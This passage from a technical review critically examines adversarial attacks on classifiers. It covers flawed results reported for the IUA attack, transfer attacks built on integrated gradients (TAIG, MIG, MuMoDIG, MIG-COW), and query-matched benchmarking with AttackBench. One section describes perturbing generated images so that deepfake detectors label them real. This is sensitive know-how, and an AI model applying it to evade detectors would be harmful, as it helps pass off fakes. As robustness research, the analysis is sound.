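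The fixed-budget attacks are also at a disadvantage on perturbation size, because nothing in them reduces the perturbation below the budget, while IUA stops at its first success. Their budgets on NSL-KDD also differed. FGSM changed values by an average of about 0.1, while PGD's mean L2 size of 3.02 requires a budget of at least 0.27 for each of the 122 values. PGD had the highest success rate on that dataset, 98.62%, but its budget was nearly three times FGSM's, so the result is weak evidence about which method is stronger.

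A fairer test of IUA would compare it with other sparse attacks. Wang and colleagues cite the paper that introduced JSMA and note that Carlini-Wagner can restrict L0, but they ran neither JSMA nor the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner. In earlier tests on MNIST, JSMA changed only about 32 pixels on average and the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner about 16, even though both had to make the network predict a chosen class. Cinà and colleagues later compared σ-zero with 11 sparse attacks, and it changed medians of 9 and 16 pixels on defended MNIST networks.

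The networks differ, and a median can be far below a mean. IUA-L2's L0 size on CIFAR-10 has a mean of 283 and a standard deviation of 472, so a minority of images with very high counts must raise the mean. Even so, these figures provide no evidence that IUA is competitive with sparse attacks already available in 2021.

### Converting the distances

IUA-L1's perturbations on MNIST have a reported mean L2 size of 31.31, which is impossible for pixel values between 0 and 1. The largest possible change, turning all 784 pixels from black to white, has an L2 size of √784, or 28. PGD's mean on CIFAR-10, 66.97, also exceeds the limit for that dataset, which is √3,072, or about 55.4.

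This is almost certainly because the distances are in standardised units. Before training, the researchers subtracted the mean from the pixel values and divided by the standard deviation. They don't give the mean or standard deviation, so converting the distances back to pixel brightness requires an assumption. If they used the usual dataset-wide figures, one standardised unit is 0.308 of the brightness range on MNIST and about 0.25 on CIFAR-10. Some CIFAR-10 code divides by about 0.20 instead, which would make the converted distances a fifth smaller.

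After conversion, the mean L2 size on MNIST is 4.5 for IUA-L2 and 6.1 for Carlini-Wagner. The table below gives the converted sizes on CIFAR-10, and its last row shows the size of the largest perturbation allowed by the usual L-infinity budget.

| CIFAR-10, brightness from 0 to 1 | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IUA-L2 | 283 | 59 | 6.7 |
| Basic iterative | 2,991 | 401 | 9.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3,055 | 530 | 12.5 |
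| PGD | 3,072 | 797 | 16.7 |
| Every value changed by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96 | 1.74 |

IUA-L2's L1 size would fit within the 8/255 budget, but its L2 size is nearly four times too large because the change is concentrated in few values. The average change to an altered value is 0.21, more than six times 8/255.

Some values must have changed much more than that, because the square of a perturbation's L2 size cannot exceed its L1 size multiplied by its largest single change. Given IUA-L2's reported means, at least one value in the test images must have changed by 3.0 standardised units or more, which is about three-quarters of the brightness range. Large individual changes are normal for a sparse attack, but they weaken the researchers' description of the perturbations as "more imperceptible".

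### Signs that the rival attacks ran badly

The CIFAR-10 figures reported for FGSM don't look like results from that attack. FGSM changes every value by the same amount, unless clipping shortens the change or the gradient is zero. If it changed all 3,072 values in every image, as reported, the L1 size of the change should be nearly the same for every image. Instead, its mean is 2,215 and its standard deviation is 858. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which work very differently, have almost the same means (2,189 and 2,122) and standard deviations (886 and 882).

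One possible cause is that the attacks clipped standardised images to the range meant for unstandardised ones. The attacks are supposed to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, but standardised MNIST pixels range from −0.42 for black to 2.82 for white. Clipping them to the 0–1 range would lighten every black pixel and darken every white one, even without an attack.

A rough calculation fits this explanation. If MNIST digits consisted only of black and white pixels, with the dataset's average brightness of 13%, clipping an unattacked digit in this way would produce an L1 size of 476 and an L2 size of 21.5. The reported sizes are 446 and 19.8 for Carlini-Wagner, and 434 and 19.1 for DeepFool, so most of the distance attributed to these two attacks could come from the clipping.

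The error doesn't seem to have affected every attack. IUA-L2 changed only 83 values per digit, which would be impossible if clipping had changed all the black pixels. FGSM's L1 size on MNIST is exactly 0.8 times its L0 size, so it moved each changed pixel by 0.8 standardised units, or about 0.25 of the brightness range, without clipping. If this reading is correct, the MNIST distances aren't comparable with one another.

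The success rates are also suspiciously low. DeepFool's success rate on CIFAR-10 is 52.63%, compared with 99.7% in Rony and colleagues' tests, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it usually needed fewer than three steps to change the prediction. Its perturbations barely cross the decision boundary, so clipping the image afterwards could easily undo them.

The basic iterative method also did poorly. It succeeded on 84.08% of CIFAR-10 images, and its perturbations had a mean L2 size five times the maximum possible under a budget of 8/255. In Dong and colleagues' test, however, it succeeded on every image with that budget.

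A second paper with the same lead authors, *DI-AA* (2021), gives further reason to doubt the Carlini-Wagner figures. It proposes an attack that ranks input values by deep Taylor decomposition, which explains a prediction by passing its score back through the network layer by layer. It also reruns the IG attack alongside FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack on new models. This time the Carlini-Wagner perturbations had a mean L2 size of 1.13 on MNIST and 0.14 on CIFAR-10, close to what other researchers had found, while those of the IG attack averaged 10.72 and 10.11.

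The IG attack's distances in *DI-AA* still appear to be in standardised units, since its L1 size on MNIST is larger than its L0 size. Converting them gives L2 sizes of about 3.3 on MNIST and 2.5 on CIFAR-10, which are still three times Carlini-Wagner's on MNIST and 18 times on CIFAR-10. In the original comparison, IUA-L2 had a smaller L2 size than Carlini-Wagner on both datasets.

### How the attacks were scored

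Wang and colleagues define the success rate as the number of adversarial examples divided by the number of inputs, but do not say whether they excluded inputs that the model already misclassified. This matters most on NSL-KDD, where the model was wrong on 21% of the test rows. If the reported rates count those rows as successes, the success rate on the remaining rows is 91.7% instead of 93.4% for IUA-L1, 87.5% instead of 90.1% for Carlini-Wagner, and 29% instead of 44% for DeepFool.

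Including rows that the model misclassified before the attack would also make IUA look sparser. According to its pseudocode, IUA changes one value before it first checks the prediction, so such a row would usually count as a success with one changed value. Without these rows, IUA-L1's mean L0 size would rise from 4.6 to about 5.7.

The researchers also don't say how many inputs each attack ran on. Four of the 21 success rates are whole percentages, which would be unlikely if they all came from thousands of inputs, so some attacks may have run on only about 100. With 100 inputs, a success rate of 54% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

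The mean sizes probably cover only successful attacks, which makes the mean misleadingly small for an attack that succeeds only on easy inputs. DeepFool's L2 size of 0.08 on NSL-KDD, the smallest in the results, covers at most 44% of the rows. Cinà and colleagues avoid this problem by recording a failed attack as an infinite distance and reporting the median over all inputs.

### Conclusions that the results don't support

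The discussion of the results contains errors that would mislead anyone who skipped the table:

- On NSL-KDD, it puts Carlini-Wagner with DeepFool as having the lowest success rate. Carlini-Wagner's 90.10% was in fact higher than the rates for FGSM and the basic iterative method.
- On MNIST, it says that Carlini-Wagner performed badly and succeeded less often than PGD. The rates were 99.22% for Carlini-Wagner and 93.90% for PGD.
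- On NSL-KDD, it says that PGD changed 60 times as many values as IUA-L1. The table gives 26 times as many.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that an L1 penalty suits tables and an L2 penalty suits images. On NSL-KDD, the two versions of IUA differ by 0.05 points in success rate and 0.01 in both L1 and L2, too little to favour either. The L2 version did much better on images. On MNIST, the L1 version's changes were five times as large in L1 as the L2 version's, although its penalty was meant to limit L1. But a poor choice of c, the weight on the penalty, could produce the same gap, and the researchers don't report the values they used. Their formula for the L1 penalty also leaves small changes unpenalised, as the previous section explained.

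Wang and colleagues published a journal version of their 2021 preprint in the *International Journal of Intelligent Systems* in 2022. Anyone who cites the preprint's figures should check them against the journal version.

### Isolating the effect of integrated gradients

The experiment could not show whether integrated gradients helped, even if every number were right, because IUA differs from the other attacks in its limit on which values can change, its objective and its stopping rule, as well as its ranking. Wang and colleagues never ran IUA or IFPA with a plain gradient ranking in place of the IG scores. *DI-AA* doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking either, because it also changes the models and settings.

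A better experiment would change only the ranking. It would use one trained network and 1,000 images that the network classifies correctly. For each image, it would select the top N values, then run the same optimiser on those values with the margin as its loss, stopping at the first misclassification. N could be 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200. The rankings, all computed on the margin and sorted by absolute size, would be:

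- the gradient at the input
- the gradient times the input value (IG with a black reference and a single point)
- IG with a black reference and 50 points
- the gradient times the distance the value can move in the harmful direction
- a random order, repeated several times

Pixel values would need to run from 0 to 1, with any standardisation done inside the model, so that black is zero and clipping works correctly.

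The second and third rankings differ only in the number of points on the path, so comparing them would isolate the effect of averaging gradients along it. Comparing the first and second would measure the effect of multiplying by the input value, which moves black pixels to the bottom of the ranking. The fourth ranking would test whether how far a pixel's value can move matters more than its distance from black.

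Every ranking is tested on the same images, so two rankings can be compared by counting the images on which one succeeds and the other fails. If there are 100 such images out of 1,000, and IG succeeds on 60 of them, its success rate is 2 points higher than the other ranking's, a difference of about two standard errors.

The experiment should also account for the number of queries each method uses. Ranking by IG with 50 points takes 100 queries. A final run could give the gradient method the same 100, enough to recompute its ranking up to 50 times as the image changes, much as JSMA does. If IG does better when each method ranks the values once but worse in this run, averaging along the path improves the ranking, but an attacker would do better to use the queries to update a simpler ranking.

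## Using integrated gradients to attack models one cannot inspect

Several transfer attacks use integrated gradients (IG) to make an adversarial example computed on a surrogate model more likely to fool the target model. Unlike IFPA and IUA, they may change every input value, and they use the IG scores to decide whether to raise or lower each one. Their adversarial examples transfer much better than those of the basic iterative method. Most of the improvement seems to come from averaging many gradients, though, and simpler ways of averaging do about as well.

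### Why adversarial examples transfer

Take the two-input classifier with margin 3·x1 − 4·x2 + 0.8 as the surrogate. With a budget of 0.15, FGSM moves the input from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.45, 0.55). Here are two possible targets, each with a margin of 1.0 at the starting point:

- The margin 4·x1 − 3·x2 − 0.2 falls to −0.05, so the attack transfers.
- The margin 3·x1 + x2 − 1.2 falls only to 0.70, because raising x2 now helps the true class.

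The first target's weights differ from the surrogate's but have the same signs, which is enough for a linear model under an L-infinity budget.

A perturbation that fools one network often fools another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes this to brittle features, which are patterns that help predict the class of normal images but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same brittle features, so a perturbation that reverses them often fools both networks.

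Some perturbations don't depend on any particular model. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes perturbations that follow the difference between the averages of two classes, which is a property of the data. But it gives a task on which adversarial examples do not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that they also transfer poorly between models with different training objectives, such as predicting labels and filling in hidden parts of an image.

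### Why attacks overfit the surrogate

A surrogate's gradient reflects both the features the surrogate shares with other networks and its own quirks. An attack that follows this gradient closely can rely on those quirks, which *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) calls overfitting the surrogate.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, measured the effect on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an L-infinity perturbation size of 16/255. FGSM fooled the surrogate on 49.2% of images, and the extra steps of the basic iterative method raised this to 99.6%. On seven other undefended networks, however, the extra steps lowered the average success rate from 28.5% to 19.6%.

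### TAIG

Huang and Kong (2022), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients*, replaced the gradient in the basic iterative method with IG scores. Their attack, TAIG, repeats

x(t+1) = clip[ x(t) − α·sign(IG(x(t))) ]

where the scores are for the true class's logit and the reference is a black image. The minus sign is there because the attack tries to lower that logit.

TAIG-S computes the scores along the usual straight path, with 30 points. TAIG-R uses a random zigzag path from the reference r to the input x, with turning points at

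r + (e/E)·(x − r) + v, for e = 0, 1, …, E

where E is 30 and v is random noise of up to ε in each input value. TAIG-R treats each segment as a short path of its own, with the segment's start as the reference and one gradient per segment, and adds up the scores.

### The sign of the IG score

TAIG-S uses only the sign of each score, which makes it much simpler than it looks. With a black reference, the score of value i is

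IGi = xi × (average slope of the logit along the path)

A pixel's brightness xi is never negative, so multiplying the average gradient by it can't reverse the sign. TAIG-S therefore takes the sign of the gradient averaged over the points on the path, as Huang and Kong point out. These points are copies of the image at 1/30 of its brightness, 2/30 and so on up to full brightness. For example, suppose the slopes for one pixel at five brightness levels are 2, 1, 1, −1 and −0.5. The basic iterative method uses only the last slope and raises the pixel, while TAIG-S uses the average, +0.5, and lowers it.

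The exception is completely black pixels, which TAIG-S leaves unchanged because their score is zero. This may be why it changed 92.1% of the values in an image at a perturbation size of 8/255, while an attack that averages ordinary gradients over scaled copies of the image changed 97.3%.

The argument is less exact for TAIG-R. A pixel with brightness 0.6 brightens by 0.02 per segment on average, but noise of up to 0.03 at each turning point makes it darken on some segments, and the gradients there count with the opposite sign. Huang and Kong describe the overall effect as averaging over images that are both dimmed and noisy.

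Huang and Kong also argue that the sign of IG approximates the sign of the ordinary gradient. On a ResNet-50, the two signs agreed on 68% of input values for the straight path and 58% for random paths, compared with about 50% by chance. If agreement were unrelated to gradient size, a small step along the straight path's IG signs would lower the logit 36% as much as a step along the gradient's own signs (68% agreement minus 32% disagreement). For random paths, the figure would be 16%.

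Their derivation implies perfect agreement on all pixels that aren't black. It assumes that a network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, has second derivatives of zero. This is true between the points where units switch on or off, but the gradient jumps at those points. The saturated function from the section on choosing input values has the same kind of jump, which is why its gradient and IG score disagree.

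A weak match with the surrogate's gradient need not hurt transfer. TAIG-R matched it less closely than TAIG-S but transferred much better.

### TAIG's results

Huang and Kong attacked 5,000 ImageNet images that all their networks classified correctly, using a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They compared TAIG with four other attacks:

- AOA changes the map of image regions that the surrogate relies on.
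- SI averages gradients over five scaled copies of the image.
- LinBP skips some of the network's non-linear units in the backward pass, which gives smoother gradients.
- NI-VT combines momentum with gradients from random points near the image.

The table gives the average success rate on five other networks at three L-infinity perturbation sizes, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In the rows marked "equal", each attack computed the same number of gradients as TAIG, which was 600, 1,500 and 3,000 at the three sizes.

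| Attack | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOA | 23.08% | 35.22% | 62.22% |
| SI | 27.00% | 44.82% | 66.98% |
| SI, equal | 27.76% | 46.69% | 75.74% |
| LinBP | 47.05% | 75.33% | 96.42% |
| LinBP, equal | 46.45% | 75.41% | 96.80% |
| NI-VT, equal | 30.31% | 48.36% | 77.48% |
| TAIG-S | 31.72% | 52.13% | 77.15% |
| TAIG-R | **52.82%** | **79.83%** | **96.90%** |

TAIG-R had the highest average at every size, although LinBP did better on one of the five networks, SENet. When both used the same number of gradients, TAIG-R's lead over LinBP shrank from 6.4 points at the smallest size to 0.1 at the largest. LinBP also needs more tuning, because its success depends on the layer where the skipping starts. On a VGG-19 surrogate at size 16/255, LinBP's best setting averaged 75.4%, compared with 90.3% for TAIG-R. With the ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TAIG-R averaged 70.8% against six defences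 at that size, compared with 45.2% for LinBP.

TAIG-S did less well. At size 0.1, it beat SI by 10 points in the first comparison but by only 1.4 points when both methods computed 3,000 gradients.

The choice of surrogate matters more than Huang and Kong suggest when they write that TAIG-R performs similarly on different surrogates. Its success rate averaged 93.3% with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate but 70.69% with Inception v3. The paper reports the Inception v3 average as 90.69%, but this is probably a misprint because it doesn't match the five success rates being averaged.

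TAIG-S and TAIG-R compute the same number of gradients, and on either path the scores add up to the change in the logit. At size 8/255, however, TAIG-R's random path raised the average success rate from 33.3% to 53.7%, which suggests that the added noise accounts for most of its advantage over TAIG-S. Estimating the integral more accurately did not help. TAIG-S's success rate stayed between 33.3% and 33.9% as the number of points on the straight path rose from 20 to 70.

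### MIG

*Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks via Momentum Integrated Gradients* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes MIG, an attack that uses the momentum rule from the section on fixed-budget attacks but adds up IG scores instead of gradients. It takes 25 steps, with 20 points on the path at each step.

The running total still behaves much like a sum of averaged gradients. Each pixel's brightness multiplies its score at every step, but brightness changes little during the attack, so it rarely affects the sign of the total. Very dark pixels are the main exception.

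Momentum integrated gradients (MIG) was designed to transfer between convolutional networks, which build up an image from local patterns, and vision transformers, which process it as a sequence of patches. With perturbations of size 16/255 and a small transformer called DeiT-S as the surrogate, MIG fooled eight other networks on 85.0% of images on average, compared with 64.5% for the ordinary momentum attack. With VGG-19, a convolutional network, as the surrogate, MIG averaged 63.5% and the momentum attack 32.0%. However, MIG computes 20 gradients per step, while the momentum attack computes one.

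Anyone reimplementing MIG should check the direction of the step. The published algorithm computes IG scores for the model's output, which the paper defines as a class probability, and adds the signs of those scores to the image. If that class is the true one, this raises its probability, so an untargeted attack should subtract the signs or compute the scores on a loss.

Ma and colleagues tested the parts of MIG separately on 1,000 images, with ViT-L, a large vision transformer, as the target. The table shows the success rates for four surrogates, beginning with those of an iterative attack that uses neither IG nor momentum.

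| Surrogate | Neither | Momentum | IG | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 52.45% | 61.50% | 62.19% | 86.33% |
| DeiT-B | 45.90% | 60.17% | 65.91% | 87.85% |
| MNAS | 18.22% | 23.05% | 28.83% | 37.45% |
| Inception-v4 | 17.84% | 16.79% | 27.36% | 50.25% |

Adding IG to the momentum attack raised success by 14 to 33 points, and adding momentum to the IG attack raised it by 9 to 24. For three of the four surrogates, using both raised success considerably more than the sum of the gains from using each alone. But this experiment can't separate the effect of IG from the effect of averaging gradients, because no version averaged 20 ordinary gradients per step.

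In a single step, IG did worse than the ordinary gradient. With DeiT-S as the surrogate, it succeeded on 19.9% of images, compared with 40.2% for FGSM. Huang and Kong found the opposite for TAIG-S, which at the two smaller sizes beat the other single-step attacks they tried. They computed IG on logits, while Ma and colleagues used probabilities, which may explain some of the difference.

Ma and colleagues attribute MIG's success to implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give the same output for every input also have the same IG scores, even if they work differently inside. But the ordinary gradient also has this property, because it too depends only on the function that the network computes. The property therefore can't explain why IG would transfer better than the gradient.

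### MuMoDIG and the choice of reference

A single black reference limits how varied the averaged gradients can be. *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses several paths with different references. These can't be arbitrary, because an unsuitable reference can make the attack move pixels in the wrong direction.

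An arbitrary reference makes the attack move many pixels in the wrong direction because the IG score includes the factor (xi − ri), which flips the score's sign wherever the reference is brighter than the image. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.4 and the average slope of the true class's logit is +2, so the attack should lower the pixel. With a black reference, the score is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the attack lowers the pixel. With a reference of 0.7, the score is −0.3 × 2 = −0.6, and the attack raises the pixel.

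Ren and colleagues avoid this by requiring monotonic paths, on which no pixel value decreases from the reference to the input. Their attack, MuMoDIG, creates references for such paths by dividing the brightness range into intervals and rounding each pixel down to the bottom of its interval. If the intervals start at 0 and 0.35, for example, a pixel of 0.4 gets a reference of 0.35 and a pixel of 0.2 gets a reference of 0. The factor is then never negative, so the attack again follows the sign of an averaged gradient wherever the input and the reference differ. MuMoDIG also applies random transformations to the image to create more paths.

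In Ren and colleagues' tests, versions of the attack with monotonic paths transferred better than MIG. MuMoDIG, which leaves out the non-monotonic paths, also did better than a version that kept them.

In almost every comparison, MuMoDIG also beat other attacks that transform the image. For example, with a MobileNet-v3 as the surrogate and the vision transformer Swin-T as the target, MuMoDIG succeeded on 62.4% of images, more than any of the other attacks.

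### How much integrated gradients contribute

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct test. It compares TAIG with a simple attack that averages ordinary gradients over scaled and noisy copies of the image, using the same number of backward passes at each step. On average over ten surrogates, the simple attack reduced the target models' accuracy more than TAIG did. Matching the number of passes per step is a better control than matching the total, because with equal totals, an attack that uses fewer passes per step could take more steps and overfit the surrogate further.

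The results for MIG in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues support the same conclusion. The table below gives average success rates on the networks mentioned earlier, excluding the surrogate, and on five defences. SIM is what Huang and Kong call SI, with momentum added, and GRA averages ordinary gradients from points near the image.

| Attack | Seven undefended networks | Five defences |
|---|---|---|
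| Basic iterative | 19.6% | 24.6% |
| Momentum | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| SIM | 48.5% | 36.5% |
| MIG | 48.4% | 36.9% |
| GRA | 71.7% | 56.6% |
| MuMoDIG | 73.0% | 47.8% |
| SIA | 81.0% | 51.7% |
| MEF | 86.7% | 60.3% |
| OPS | 96.5% | 82.0% |

MIG and SIM performed almost identically, on average and on each network. The analysis of the sign predicts this, since both methods add momentum to gradients averaged over scaled copies. SIM may need less computation, because it uses five copies per step by default and MIG uses 20 points, but Wang, Ge and colleagues do not say how many gradients each attack computed in the benchmark.

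MuMoDIG did far better than MIG but was well behind the strongest attacks, SIA, MEF and OPS, none of which uses IG. SIA applies different transformations to different blocks of the image, MEF searches for perturbations that keep the loss high across a whole neighbourhood, and OPS combines random transformations with random perturbations.

Random transformations can also help without extra gradients. Li and colleagues added noise, resized and shifted the image, and dropped random patches of the perturbation, computing one gradient per step. They also used a form of momentum, which combines gradients from different steps, so using a new transformation at each step averages gradients over many altered images. With perturbations of size 8/255, this reduced the targets' average accuracy to 42.4%, compared with 91.6% for the basic iterative method.

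One result does favour IG. Ma and colleagues added MIG to three attacks that transform the image, including SIM, and raised success by about 5 to 23 percentage points on various targets. But MIG replaces one gradient with 20, so each step requires much more computation, and they did not give the original attacks the same number of gradients.

Given these results, there is little evidence that IG improves transfer beyond the effect of averaging gradients. A paper that proposes a new IG attack should therefore compare it with an attack that uses ordinary gradients, the same transformations, and the same number of gradients per step.

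### MIG-COW on deepfake detectors

Attacks that transfer well between ImageNet classifiers can fail on other tasks. Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *MIG-COW*, tried to make deepfake detectors classify generated images as real. Their attack combines several surrogates at each step:

1. Compute IG scores on each surrogate and average them to get a shared direction.
2. Find the weighted combination of the surrogates' scores on which they overlap least, and remove the part that follows the shared direction.
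3. Add the two directions, giving the shared one a weight of β and the other 1 − β.
4. Update the image using momentum and the sign of the total.

The second step uses the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix of similarities between the surrogates' scores. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, and the published algorithm has no rule for choosing it. With two surrogates whose scores are equally large and positively correlated, the combination is the first set of scores minus the second, or the reverse, depending on the sign. At β = 0.75, the attack would then give one surrogate nearly three times the weight of the other, and which one would depend on the numerical software.

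Seo and colleagues added perturbations with an L-infinity size of 0.02 to 1,403 generated images, using two convolutional detectors as surrogates. They then tested the perturbed images on two hidden detectors from a public competition.

| Attack | Surrogates | Hidden detectors |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 58.31% | 4.02% |
| Momentum | 91.00% | 6.26% |
| MIG | 93.48% | 6.77% |
| MIG-COW | 99.96% | 7.16% |

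MIG-COW fooled the surrogates almost every time but rarely fooled the hidden detectors. It beat MIG on the hidden detectors by about 11 successes in 2,806 attempts, too few to show that it transfers better. The competition's score also counted success on the surrogates and similarity to the original image, so MIG-COW could win despite transferring poorly.

Adding a third surrogate lowered MIG-COW's success rate on the hidden detectors to 5.60% and MIG's to 5.35%, but raised the ordinary momentum attack's to 7.59%, the highest of any attack in the experiment. The new surrogate was a vision transformer with the same architecture as one of the hidden detectors, but it recognised only about 70% of the unaltered fakes. Even on the detector with the matching architecture, MIG-COW's success rate fell from 3.5% to 1.5%. A surrogate that performs the task well may therefore be more useful than one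 that only shares the target's architecture.

### Adversarially trained surrogates

The surrogate's training can matter as much as the attack. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, December 2025) ran MIG on four surrogate architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and tested the resulting images on eight larger architectures, also in both versions. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet images attacked with perturbations of size 16/255, so a lower figure means better transfer.

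| Surrogate's training | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates transferred better to both kinds of target, by 35 points against adversarially trained targets and 6 points against ordinary ones. Comparisons across a row are less reliable because the adversarially trained targets already misclassified roughly 30–40% of images without any attack.

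Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on whole objects more than on fine texture, so a perturbation that disrupts object-level features affects many networks. They support this with IG maps of an ostrich. The adversarially trained network's map highlights the bird's head, body and legs, while the ordinary network's highlights feathers and background. A few maps can illustrate this explanation, but they don't establish that it is why the perturbation affects many networks.

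Whether an adversarially trained surrogate produces adversarial examples that transfer better also depends on the attack. Li and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate with an adversarially trained one, using perturbations of size 8/255. With the basic iterative method, the target models were 87.8% accurate on examples made with the ordinary surrogate and 47.5% accurate on those made with the adversarially trained one. With a stronger attack that combined random transformations and momentum, the ordinary surrogate worked better, reducing accuracy to 35.7%, compared with 43.0% for the adversarially trained one.

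The strength of the adversarial training may matter too. Awad and colleagues trained with perturbations of only 2/255, an eighth of the size they used in the attack. In Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, described in the first section, attacks from an adversarially trained surrogate transferred poorly to an undefended target. An evaluator with the resources should try both kinds of surrogate with the strongest attack available and report the lower of the two target accuracies.

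## Comparing attacks at equal computing cost

An attack with more computing time usually finds more or smaller perturbations, so a weaker method can look better if it is allowed to run longer. Counting queries to the model gives a common measure of how much computation each attack uses. AttackBench and the 2026 study by Scionis and colleagues are the two largest comparisons that count queries, and neither includes an attack guided by integrated gradients.

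### Counting queries

Each forward or backward pass counts as one query, so computing an ordinary gradient requires two queries. The totals below are for one input at the stated settings.

| Attack | Settings | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one step | 2 |
| DeepFool | three steps, ten classes | 34 |
| PGD | 40 steps, one run | 80 |
| IUA on MNIST | 83 values, one step per value | 266 |
| IUA on MNIST | 83 values, ten steps per value | 1,760 |
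| IUA on CIFAR-10 | 283 values, one step per value | 666 |
| IUA on CIFAR-10 | 283 values, ten steps per value | 5,760 |
| TAIG | 20 steps, 30 gradients each | 1,200 |
| TAIG | 100 steps, 30 gradients each | 6,000 |
| σ-zero | 1,000 steps | 2,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner | nine values of c, 10,000 steps each | 180,000 |

DeepFool's total is 30 backward passes (one per class at each step) and four forward passes (including the final check). The Carlini-Wagner total assumes nine values of c and no early stopping. Rony and colleagues' full searches took only about 43,000 to 108,000 queries per image, probably because some runs stopped early.

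The IUA totals are based on the mean number of values that the L2 version changed in tests by Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues don't report how many points they used to compute the IG scores or how many steps they ran per value. With 50 points, computing the scores takes 100 queries, and each step after that takes two. On CIFAR-10, the attack needs almost nine times as many queries with ten steps per value as with one.

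Failed attacks use many more queries than successful ones. If IUA frees all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image without fooling the model, it uses about 6,200 queries even at one step per value. At the reported success rate of 83.24%, including failures raises the average number of queries from 666 to about 1,600. The published pseudocode would never finish on an image where the attack fails, because it exits the outer loop only when the attack succeeds. A reimplementation needs to exit the loop once every value is free as well.

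In their main comparison at a perturbation size of 0.1, Huang and Kong gave TAIG 3,000 gradients but SI only 500 and LinBP only 300. When SI and LinBP also got 3,000 gradients, SI's average success rate rose by almost nine points and LinBP's by less than half a point. Because extra computation helps some attacks far more than others, readers can't correct an unequal comparison by scaling the results.

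### How AttackBench works

AttackBench runs every attack under the same limit and scores it over the whole robustness curve. The procedure of Cinà and colleagues has five steps:

1. Choose a varied set of models, both defended and undefended.
2. Run each attack with a cap of 2,000 queries per image, and record the smallest successful perturbation it finds.
3. For each image, take the smallest perturbation that any attack found. These distances give the best known robustness curve for that model.
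4. Score each attack by how close its own curve comes to the best known one.
5. Average the scores over the models and rank the attacks separately for each norm.

AttackBench enforces the cap without editing the attack's code by wrapping the model in a query counter. After 2,000 queries, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but makes no more progress. The wrapper also keeps the best adversarial example it has seen, because some attack code returns the last one instead.

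Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD need an extra search to find the smallest perturbation budget that works. AttackBench runs them up to ten times per image with different budgets and divides the 2,000 queries among the runs. In L-infinity, it starts at 1/255, doubles the budget after each failure and halves it after each success until it has both a failure and a success, then searches between those two budgets. For example, an attack that needs 5/255 fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255. The remaining six runs narrow the gap from 4/255 to about 0.06/255.

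### The optimality score

The score compares areas under robustness curves. Write ρ for the model's clean accuracy, E for the size at which the best known curve reaches zero, A for the area under the attack's curve from 0 to E, and A* for the area under the best known curve. Then

score = (ρ·E − A) / (ρ·E − A*)

An attack that matches the best known curve scores 1, and one that fools no additional images scores 0.

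Take the five images from the first section and suppose two attacks find these smallest perturbations:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Area up to 0.09 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack P | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.034 | 95% |
| Attack Q | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.038 | 85% |
| Best of both | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.032 | 100% |

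The area is the average distance, with any distance above E counted as E. Here ρ is 0.8 and E is 0.09, so ρ·E is 0.072. Attack P scores (0.072 − 0.034)/(0.072 − 0.032), or 95%. Its distance of 0.10 on the last image counts as 0.09, so it would have gotten the same score if it had failed on that image.

The most robust image also sets the scale for the others. If both attacks needed 0.9 on image 5, their scores would rise to 99.6% and 98.9%, even with no change on the other four images. A score of 98% therefore doesn't mean that an attack's perturbations are within 2% of the smallest known, and two attacks whose scores differ by one point can differ greatly on typical images.

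### AttackBench's results

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original authors' code. They used the full CIFAR-10 test set with five models, and 5,000 ImageNet images with four models and fewer implementations. They report 815 experiments, but their counts add up to 650.

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet | Worst on CIFAR-10 |
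|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% | PDPGD, 39.3% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | AutoPGD, 98% | Brendel-Bethge (Foolbox), 24% |
| L2 | DDN and AutoPGD, 92.9% | DDN, over 98% | Basic iterative (ART), 22.6% |
| L-infinity | Targeted AutoPGD, 97.6% | Targeted AutoPGD, 99.2% | Brendel-Bethge (Foolbox), 32% |

The published summary gives Brendel-Bethge 38% in L1, but its scores on the five models average 24%.

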